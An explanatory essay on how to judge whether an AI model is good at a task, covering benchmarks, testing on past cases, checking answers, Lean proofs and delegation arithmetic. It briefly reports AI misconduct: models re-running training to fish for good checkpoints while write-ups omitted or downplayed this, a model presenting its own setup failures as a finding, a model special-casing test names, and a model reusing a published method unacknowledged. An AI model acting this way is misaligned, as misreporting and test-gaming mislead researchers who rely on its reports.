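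The write-ups overstated how well the methods worked. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A researcher therefore had to check every result, and the time this took has to be counted as part of the work of using the model.

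The human method was hard to beat, though, because Owen and Bye picked a published success. Most researchers with the same budget would presumably not have invented anything as good. The models lost to one of the better ideas in the field, so a company can't infer from that result how they compare with the researcher it could actually assign to the problem.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses the same two cases and argues that success on narrow, easily verified tasks is weak evidence of ability to do this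 kind of research. Two cases are very few, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. But the result agrees with Epoch's, and in both studies the models' weakness was research rather than programming.

### Why a benchmark score may not carry over

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Even a well-designed one measures performance only on those tasks and under its own conditions, which may differ from those of a user's work.

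The model may have seen the test's answers in training. While Owen and Bye were finishing their study, newer models came out whose training material probably included the paper with the human method. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without mentioning where it came from. It had also searched the code it was given for the method's name. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model had become more inventive. A user who tests a model on famous textbook cases could likewise mistake recall for ability.

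Benchmark tasks usually include everything needed to solve them, while a real request may depend on an old email or an unwritten rule that everyone in the office knows. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) used private code licensed from real businesses for tasks such as correcting billing and calculating taxes. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. This figure is rough because there were only ten tasks, but it gives a business with unusual rules reason to be cautious about higher scores on public code.

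A model's performance also depends on who uses it and how. Experts wrote the physics problems, and Chandra and colleagues set the reasoning effort of most models to the maximum. Patwardhan and colleagues found that more reasoning effort and more context both improved the work on GDPval. Someone who types one line into a free chatbot is therefore not using the system these studies tested. Chandra and colleagues expect feedback from a physicist to substantially improve even the weakest agents they tested, so a skilled user could do better than the benchmark score.

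Companies replace models every few months. A new version with a higher average score can still be worse at a particular task, so the user should repeat the test after each change. Bad results also go out of date. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, researcher Anson Ho tried models on his own tasks, and they failed all of them. Within a year, Epoch AI had partly handed over the making of its basic charts to models.

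Some benchmarks are also faulty. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and could not assess the other four because too little information about them had been published.

### A test on past cases

The surest way to find out whether a model is better at a particular job is to test it on cases from that job whose answers are already known. For example, an office might want to know whether a model would sort insurance claims more accurately than its clerk.

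1. Take the last 60 settled claims in order, so that nobody can pick out the easy or memorable ones.
2. Decide in advance what counts as right and which mistakes would be serious. Ho's standard was that the product had to be good enough for him to want to use it.
3. Give the model exactly what the clerk had at the time, including the bad scans and leaving out anything that came to light later. Use a new conversation for each claim and keep the first answer.
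4. Remove the names from both sets of decisions and ask somebody else to mark them.

If the office improves its instructions to the model during testing, it needs fresh claims for the final test, because the new instructions may suit only the 60 claims it has already used. Running the model several times and keeping the best answer would inflate the results, as it did in Owen and Bye's study.

If the model gets all 60 cases right, its true error rate could still be above zero. By the *rule of three*, no errors in *n* cases means the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so the limit for 60 cases is about 5%. The rule comes from the chance of getting *n* right answers in a row, which is (1 − *e*)ⁿ if the error rate is *e*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate at which the model would still make no errors at least one time in twenty. The natural logarithm of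 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *e* is about −*e* when *e* is small, so *e* is about 3/*n*.

The upper limit on the model's error rate falls slowly as the number of error-free cases grows. After 20 such cases, the error rate could still be as high as 15%. The engineer with the billing system needed a model that was right about 98.5% of the time, which would take 200 error-free cases to establish. Establishing a limit of one error in a thousand would take 3,000, more than most offices could collect. When an error would be disastrous, a small test can rule a model out but can't show that it is safe to use unchecked.

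A single error raises the 95% limit considerably, to about 7.7% for one error in 60 and about 9% for one in 50, as in the physics study. Two cases can establish little. At the same confidence level, the two failures in Kirgis and colleagues' study rule out only a success rate above 78%.

These limits assume that the cases are independent and resemble future cases. Sixty attempts at ten claims are much weaker evidence than sixty different claims. In the physics study, GLM made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread through the set, which was largely why it scored lower with web search than without.

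To compare the model with the clerk, the office should look at the claims that only one of them got right. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clerk right** | 49 | 2 |
| **Clerk wrong** | 6 | 3 |

The model got 55 claims right and the clerk 51. On 52 of the claims, both were right or both were wrong, so those claims don't show which is better. The model was right on six of the other eight. If the two were equally good, each of these eight would be like a coin toss, and six or more heads in eight tosses happen about 14% of the time. The office has some reason to prefer the model but should try more claims before it relies on the difference. If the model had been right on all eight, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since the chance of eight heads in eight tosses is 1 in 256.

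The office should also read the mistakes to see how much time each one wastes. Suppose each of the clerk's nine errors wastes an hour, as do four of the model's five, but the model's fifth wastes two 40-hour weeks. The model's errors then waste 84 hours and the clerk's waste nine, even though the model was right more often. One such error in 60 cases gives only a rough idea of how often to expect another, but the office now knows that it can happen and can look for a way to catch it.

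Some errors are easier to notice than others. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra wrongly dismissed two physics problems as impossible, so a user would at least know there was no answer to act on. Claude Opus 5.5's mistakes were subtler. In one problem, it took its starting values from a related paper instead of from the question, and the result would have looked like any other answer. GPT-6 Astra made a worse error in a small experiment it ran for Epoch. It set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models being tested. The false finding was more serious than the wrong setting because it could have been published.

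### When the model is better than the answer key

All this assumes that the known answers are right. In the physics study some were wrong, and each time the experts corrected a solution, the corrected version agreed with GPT-6 Astra's.

Errors in the answer key limit the score a model can get. Suppose a fraction *k* of the key's answers are right, a fraction *p* of the model's answers are right, and the model and the key never make the same mistake. The model is then marked right only when both are right, so if their errors are independent, its measured score is *p* × *k*. With a key that is 90% right, a model that is right 98% of the time scores about 88%, and a perfect model scores 90%.

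As a model improves, a larger share of its apparent errors are really errors in the answer key. If a model is right 70% of the time, 37 of every 100 answers are marked wrong under the same key, and about 7 of those are actually right. If a model is right 98% of the time, about 12 are marked wrong, and about 10 of those are right. Somebody therefore has to investigate each disagreement between a strong model and the key before counting it as an error, although it is reasonable to assume the key is correct when the model is weak.

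The comparison is fairer if a third person sees both answers without labels, because somebody who knows which one came from the model may lean towards it or against it. If the correct answer eventually becomes known, as when a surgeon finds out whether a lump was malignant, that is better than another opinion. Some disagreements will be due to flaws in the question. Chandra and colleagues found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and they changed the marking to accept the models' different choices.

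It also helps to check a few cases where the model and the key agree. Graders who recheck only the disagreements can find the key's errors but will miss any that the model shares. The physics answers are numbers that nobody could guess, so two independent mistakes would hardly ever match. But some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, and a mistake from such a tool could appear in both the key and the model's answer.

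### A better method that gives no reasons

A model may win a fair test even if nobody can explain how it reached its answers. Psychologists faced a similar situation when simple formulas began to outperform trained clinicians. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a patient would respond to treatment. A clinician can weigh the facts of a case in their head, or a clerk can put them into a formula based on past cases. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of the roughly twenty studies Meehl found.

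*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well, which still favours the formula if it costs less to use. The clinicians' experience made no consistent difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the patient.

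Clinicians objected that a formula describes only the average case, while they treat individuals, some of whom are unusual. Meehl himself gave the best-known example, in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should ignore the formula.

Defenders of the formula accept the example but deny that it is typical. A broken leg is a plain fact, and everyone agrees that it will keep someone from going out for the evening. Most exceptions clinicians see in practice are much less certain, and each time they overrule the formula they may be replacing a right prediction with a wrong one. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, argue that clinicians find too many exceptions. They cite work by Lewis Goldberg, in which judges used a personality questionnaire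 to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. A simple rule got 70% right, the average judge 62% and the best judge 67%. Even when the judges could see the rule's result for each patient, they did worse than if they had always followed it. So an expert who claims to recognise exceptions should record each one and count how often overruling the formula was right.

The precedent supports relying on a language model that has a better record, even if it can't explain its answers. But that record is harder to establish than a formula's, because a model can give different answers to the same question and its maker may replace it within months. A language model has one advantage in broken-leg cases, which is that the user can add a fact to the question and ask again, while a formula has no place for a fact its designers left out.

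## Judging how far an answer can be checked

A model with a good record still gets some answers wrong, and the record doesn't show which ones. The user has to check an answer to find out, and this is much easier for some tasks than for others.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares the work of checking an answer with the work of producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many numbers, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as working it out. Looking up every claim in a factual essay may take longer than writing the essay did. The difference can be even greater for scientific hypotheses. Wei's example is a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and would take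 years to test.

Even when a complete check takes a lot of work, a quick partial one may be possible. Checking only the last digit of the 900-digit sum, for example, takes a second. If the wrong answers were random numbers, this would catch nine in ten of them. But a common mistake in adding long numbers is to drop a carry somewhere in the middle, which leaves the last digit correct. A partial check that catches most random errors may therefore catch few of the mistakes that actually occur.

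Wei gives five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution.
5. The check ranks solutions from worse to better, rather than only passing or failing them.

Wei claims that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this "verifier's law". The reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A fast automatic check can score millions of attempts. If Wei is right, models will tend to be best at tasks where users can most easily catch their mistakes and weaker where users can't check, which is a second reason for caution there.

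Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he notes that tasks without the first four properties rarely become popular benchmarks, so this record includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The two cases that Kirgis and colleagues studied also fit the law, because the agents failed only at the research, which no program could grade.

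A model may also fail to learn a task whose answers are easy to check. Multiplying the proposed factors of a large number shows at once whether they are right. But a wrong guess gives no hint of how to improve it, so a model could practise for a very long time without getting better. This task fails Wei's fifth condition. He suggests getting round the condition by averaging passes and fails over many examples, but this works only if some attempts succeed.

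A model trained against a check learns to pass it, which may be easier than doing the task. Bowman's program, for example, treated the names in his tests as special cases. Passing a test is better evidence if the model couldn't have prepared for it.

### Whether checking is easier in general

The P ≠ NP conjecture in computer science is roughly that a computer can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. This seems to support many people's expectation that checking is easier than solving almost everywhere. Sceptics reply that the conjecture covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it gives no reason to expect easy checking elsewhere.

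Checking an answer can be harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A less extreme case is a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Making one takes only a multiplication, but someone who receives a very large number may have to factor it to confirm that it has this property.

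One reply is that users can reject answers they can't check. If they ask for a program that stops and receive one too complicated to follow, they can ask for a simpler one. They can also ask for evidence along with the answer. For example, the claim that a number is the product of two primes is much easier to check if the answer includes the primes.

Another reply is that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. Finding out whether a program has a security hole may take weeks, but a person who is shown the hole can often confirm it in minutes. One model could therefore search for flaws in another's work, and a person would judge only the flaws it reports.

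Sceptics reply that users will send back only answers that look suspicious. An attacker, or a model that has learned to pass inspection, could produce code that looks simple but contains a hidden fault. The defender has to inspect the whole program, because an attacker needs only one hole. Fixing reported flaws one at a time also never shows that none are left.

The optimists then ask for an example of a flaw that people can't recognise even after somebody explains it. Sceptics say such flaws would mostly go unnoticed, so the lack of examples is weak evidence. They also cite juries, which hear lawyers attack each other's reasoning and are still unreliable. But juries can go wrong for other reasons, so this argument is weak too.

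Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of claim as one. It is often easy to check a claim that something exists when the answer shows where it is, but usually hard to check a claim that something is absent or that nothing is missing. If a model finds a clause in a lease that lets the tenant leave early, the tenant can read that clause, but if it reports that there is no such clause, the tenant has to read the whole lease to check. Wei's example of a website like Instagram involves both kinds. As he writes, a layperson can quickly see whether the site works, but can't see whether it leaks passwords.

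### What each kind of check proves

The table ranks common checks roughly by how firmly a pass rules out the errors that the check is meant to catch.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what the user intended |
| Running tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the tests are right |
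| Recomputing | Two calculations agree | Whether it was the right calculation |
| Looking up a source | The source exists and supports the claim | Whether the source is right, and what the answer omits |
| Expert reading | A qualified person found no error | Errors that the expert missed |
| Waiting for the outcome | The answer fitted what happened | Whether it was right or lucky |
| Asking another model | A second model found no error | Errors that both models make |

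A check near the top can still be the wrong one, because it may cover only part of what the user needs to know. An accountant who recomputes a model's total on a calculator can be almost certain of the arithmetic, but the total is still wrong if the model overlooked three invoices. A colleague who knows the client might have noticed they were missing.

Checking a source takes three steps. The first is to confirm that the link opens and that the quoted sentence appears on the page, which a program can do more consistently than a language model. The second is to judge whether the sentence supports the claim, which requires a reader. The third is to check whether the source itself is wrong or out of date.

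Outcomes often become known only after the decision, and a single one can mislead, even though outcomes seem like the most direct evidence. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. A patient who recovers after taking a recommended remedy might have recovered without it. For these answers, outcomes are more useful for building up a model's track record than for checking one reply.

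### Mathematics and machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians could not read the manuscripts as fast as the model wrote them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for research at this level (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

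About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, and none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before, so a wrong sign that breaks the argument will make the check fail. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, explain that Lean is suitable for proofs written by AI because only the kernel has to be trustworthy, not the proof's author.

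Researchers cannot personally verify every result, a problem that *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Formal verification helps, but translating a proof into Lean used to take so much expert labour that few mathematicians did it. Taylor now uses AI to verify his own papers, and his *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) provides instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow.

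Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that this is the statement the mathematician had in mind. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. A short Lean version seems to express exactly this, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof.

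Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would soon notice that mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. If the code required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the theorem would be true only because no number qualifies, and Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of it.

Reading the statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom has announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. This makes sense for a classification, since a badly defined group would probably make the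 list wrong and the theorem unprovable, but a proof could still exist if the statement were too weak.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem dating from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code always covers the main theorem, but somebody who assumed so would be wrong about one time in eight.

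Sometimes a formal proof establishes only slightly less than the paper claims. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. The paper gives a faster algorithm, and the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper does. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who needs the stronger one has to rely on the paper.

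The user also has to confirm that the kernel ran and accepted the whole proof. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena to look at 13 million lines of code. The first computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean lets authors mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add an unproved assumption, so a reviewer should have Lean list the assumptions behind the theorem. The kernel can also have bugs, and Xena mentions one that could have let a false proof through. A second checking program reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to pass both.

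Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) raises a philosophical objection that applies even if everything is in order. It argues that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority, and that a mathematician only knows the result after studying the proof. For an engineer who wants to use the theorem, Lean's kernel is a better authority than most human referees, but a mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true still has to read the proof.

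### What expert readers add to a proof

Another AI proof from October 2026, about two standard problems, shows how expert reading differs from a machine check. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the usual algorithm takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps. Computer scientists widely believed that no algorithm could reduce either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft written two years earlier that explains why. Many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, but no theorem connected either problem to a much larger class of hard problems, as theorems do for NP.

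An internal Anthropic model found a proof that both hypotheses were wrong. Two specialists, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, then read and rewrote it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) reports that the exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Even for a billion numbers, the first improvement would save less than 2% of the steps, so it has no practical use. But researchers had relied on the two hypotheses to argue that dozens of other problems were also hard.

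Alman and Williams checked the model's proof for errors and also improved it. The proof introduced new machinery where it could have cited existing results, and it left out many citations. The model's algorithm also relied on random choices. The two specialists removed the unnecessary parts, found a version that needs no randomness, and extended the method to a potentially harder problem. Lean would have accepted the original proof, if correct, without making any of these improvements.

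Rewriting a proof is also a better check than reading it through, because someone who rebuilds each step will probably notice if one doesn't work. But rewriting this proof required people who knew both the theory of hard problems and fast methods for multiplying matrices, and there are far too few such people to do the same for 722 manuscripts. It makes sense to have Lean check the proofs and to reserve the experts' time for the statements and the few results that many others will build on.

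### Software and the limits of tests

Most programmers check software by running tests, which feed the program chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Once written, tests run quickly and without human help, but they can't cover everything. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

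A proof can cover every possible input. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The converted code passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. "Correct" here means that the code meets a formal statement. If that statement required only that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original, for example, the proof wouldn't show whether the program is fast enough to use.

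Tests can also reject code that works. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has models fix real bugs in open-source projects and uses the projects' tests to check the fixes. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI declared it no longer useful in February 2026, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had also audited some of the tests and found that many of them rejected correct solutions. This can happen if a test requires a particular function name or error message that wasn't in the bug report.

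The opposite problem is code that passes the tests but that no project would accept. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to measure this by asking whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They judged whether the change worked and kept to its purpose, as well as its style and the quality of the tests. A solution that fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential scores zero. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified.

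Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) sets a higher standard than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the maintainers' requirements are stricter. Six leading models scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 and between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 49.1% in Anthropic's own comparison. These scores are weighted averages over the criteria, so a score near 50% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge about half of the changes.

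Cognition, which makes a coding agent, finds that models have trouble inferring what users want, respecting unstated constraints and anticipating the long-term effects of a change. Tests rarely cover these, so a team that expects to maintain its code for years needs someone to read it even if every test passes. Someone writing a script to rename holiday photos can run it on a copy of the folder and look at the result.

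### Checking one model with another

You can ask a second model to check any kind of answer in seconds, but *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) warns that this can be circular. It gives the example of translation, where the only way to fully verify a translated paragraph is to translate it. If checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, it is unclear how much a second model's approval adds.

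A second model catches fewer of the first model's errors when both make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model is wrong 10% of the time and the second catches 80% of those errors, so 2% of all answers are undetected errors. If half of the first model's errors come from a misconception that the second model shares, the second may catch none of that half. If it still catches 80% of the rest, it catches only 40% of the errors overall, and 6% of all answers are undetected errors.

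There is good evidence that models tend to accept mistakes they were already inclined to make. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve models proposed answers in more than ten million trials, on tasks ranging from arithmetic to molecular biology. The more likely a model was to give an answer unprompted, the more easily it accepted that answer when proposed. In their example, a faulty calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. The last digit is right, and a model already inclined to make this mistake may take the result as confirmation.

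The models also failed to act on their own checks. On problems with logical constraints, models that had correctly judged a proposed answer invalid still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they solved the problem with that answer in view. In the most extreme case, a model rejected every invalid answer when judging it in isolation, then used all of them when solving the problems. So someone who shows a model a draft and asks for a corrected version may get the same errors back, even if the model could have identified them.

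It is safer to ask the second model to solve the problem without seeing the first answer, then compare the two. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, so they are worth a closer look. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, especially if both models come from the same company or used the same faulty source. The second model can also look for specific flaws in the first answer for a person to confirm. Having models argue against each other extends this idea and suits answers that nobody available can check.

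### Checking a sample of the claims

When a full check would take too long, the user can check some of the claims. Suppose a report makes 40 claims, two of which are false, and the reader checks *k* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one of the false ones is

1 − (40 − *k*)(39 − *k*)/(40 × 39).

The fraction is the chance that both false claims are among those the reader didn't check.

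| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one false claim | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 76% | 24% |
| 31 | 95% | 60% |

If two of a report's 40 claims are false, a reader who checks ten will find nothing wrong 56% of the time, so they learn fairly little from finding no errors. Checking half of the claims finds both false ones only about a quarter of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reader has to check 31 claims, and at that point it makes sense to check the other nine as well.

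A spot-check can quickly reveal that a report is unusable, but it can't show that a report is free of errors. If ten of a report's 40 claims were false, checking ten claims at random would find at least one false claim 96% of the time. A reader who finds one should either check the remaining claims or send the report back, since correcting that claim alone would leave any others in place.

These figures are correct only if the reader recognises every false claim they check. If the reader recognises only 80% of false claims, the chance of finding one in a sample of ten falls from 44% to about 36%. The sample must also be random, because readers who check the claims that are easiest to look up will mostly test well-known facts, which models are least likely to get wrong. It is better to check every claim that would do serious harm if false, and then a random sample of the others.

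### Asking for an answer that is easier to check

Users can often make an answer quicker to check by changing what they ask for. Suppose each of the 40 claims in that report takes eight minutes to verify, most of it spent finding the right passage. A user could then check ten claims in 80 minutes. If the model gives a page number and a short quotation for each claim, and this cuts the time to two minutes per claim, the user could check all 40 in the same time.

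The reader should search the document to confirm that the quotation appears there, and read the sentences around it. A model can quote a sentence accurately but leave out a following sentence that retracts it.

For calculations, it helps to ask for a spreadsheet or a short program instead of a total, so that the user can see which figures went in, change one and check whether the result changes as it should. A user can check a claim that something exists by asking for an example, and a claim that a rule always holds by asking for a proof. It is easy to confirm that a product meets a specification, as in Narayanan's example, but harder to confirm that it is the cheapest one that does, because the user would have to rule out a cheaper one being sold elsewhere.

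Some of the work of checking an answer is best done before the model gives it. Wei observes that an answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases do the same for code. A programmer can write the tests first and keep a few hidden from the model, so it can't tailor its code to them. In Lean, a mathematician can write or approve the formal statement first and leave only the proof to the model.

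Restricting the form of the answer can also rule out classes of error. Many websites let visitors format their comments with a few simple symbols but don't accept web code, because it is hard to tell whether web code is harmless. Similarly, a shop using a model to sort customers' complaints can have it choose from a fixed list of twelve categories. A program can then reject any answer that isn't on the list, and a person only has to judge whether the category fits.

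*LLM's Verification Problem* describes the task of finding one number in a particular table in each of a million PDF files. The tables have irregular names, and some are blurred images. The form of the model's answer greatly affects how easily a person can check it. If the model returns only the number, the person has to open the file, find the table and read the cell, which repeats the whole job. If it also returns the page number and a picture of the table with the cell marked, the person can compare the number with the picture in a few seconds, but might still miss a second, corrected table later in the file. To find out how often this happens, somebody has to search a random sample of the files from beginning to end.

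## Giving a partly competent model part of the task

A quick and reliable check lowers the success rate a model needs to be worth using. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, asking the model takes ten minutes and reviewing its work takes twenty. A success then saves two and a half hours, and a failure wastes half an hour. On average, the person saves time if the model succeeds more than one time in six. In the letters used earlier, the break-even success rate is (*c* + *v*)/*w*, assuming that the review catches every failure and the person's own work is always right. If the review took two hours, the break-even rate would be 72%.

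A model can therefore fail at most of what it attempts and still be useful. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model behind OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts had been given about 4,000 problems. It made progress on fewer than one in ten.

### Success rates within one job

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish tasks for the company's own researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

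With the times assumed in the first example, delegating a three-hour task saves an average of 112 minutes if the model's success rate is 79%, and 15 minutes if it is 25%. The second saving disappears if the review takes more than 35 minutes, which is quite likely for code that many users depend on. A team that knew only the overall success rate would delegate both tasks and might lose time on the second.

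OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so some of the improvement could come from choosing tasks that suit agents better. The rates also cover only work that researchers thought worth handing over, so agents would probably do worse on tasks picked at random.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers used agents for implementation and experiments but still rarely used them for high-level planning. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The best division of work may therefore soon change.

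### Roles for a model that is often wrong

A model that proposes candidates can be useful even if most of them are wrong, as long as the person can quickly recognise a good one. *The generation vs verification delta explains why LLM's are useful*, a post on the blog Simian Words, compares this to finding the missing piece of a jigsaw, which clearly fits without anyone having to rule out the other pieces. Its other example is a logo, which the client can judge without knowing how the designer arrived at it. But the client can't tell by looking at the logo whether another company already uses it, so somebody still has to search the trademark register.

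Scientists also ask models for candidate ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Those exploring research directions often asked the model what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of the model's answers, and more often when the request needed greater expertise.

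When a model searches an archive, the person has to read each document it finds and estimate how many relevant ones it missed. Two separate searches give a rough estimate. If one finds 20 relevant letters, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, then the first search found 80% of the second's letters. If it also found 80% of all the relevant letters, the archive contains about 25. The two lists contain 23 different letters, so about two are missing. The real number missing is probably higher, because a letter in bad handwriting is hard for both searches to find.

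Drafting takes more judgment from the person, who has to decide what the document should say and check every claim in it. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team behind the coding tool Kiro. Early one Sunday morning, less than 14 minutes after an alarm, the agent had written a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step, and the engineer on call only had to read it and decide what to do. About 97% of the agent's operations only read data, so most of its mistakes could do no damage unless the engineer acted on them. This is a vendor's account of one good night, so it is weak evidence of how often the diagnoses are right. An engineer who doubts a diagnosis should look at the logs, since the draft won't include a cause that the agent never considered.

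Converting a list from one format to another requires little judgment, but the person should still compare the row counts and totals before and after. They also have to decide what any ambiguous value means. For example, 03/04/2026 is 3 April in London and 4 March in New York, and the converted list may look fine either way. For a long list, it is safer to have the model write a conversion program, because a program applies the same rules to every row and the person can test it on a few difficult rows.

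A model that criticises a draft produces a list of suspected faults, and a person has to check each one. Suppose the model raises 30 objections, six of them are justified, and each objection takes five minutes to check. The person then spends an average of 25 minutes per real fault, which is worthwhile for a contract but not for a lunch menu.

Anyone who wants a second opinion from a model should write down their own answer before reading the model's. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people who saw a model's suggestions first often adopted wrong ones. A second opinion can help even from a less accurate source. Suppose a bookkeeper decides whether each expense is deductible and is right 90% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 expenses in 100, including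 eight of the bookkeeper's ten errors. The bookkeeper can re-examine just those 26, but should not simply defer to the model, because the bookkeeper was right about 18 of them.

### Repeated attempts

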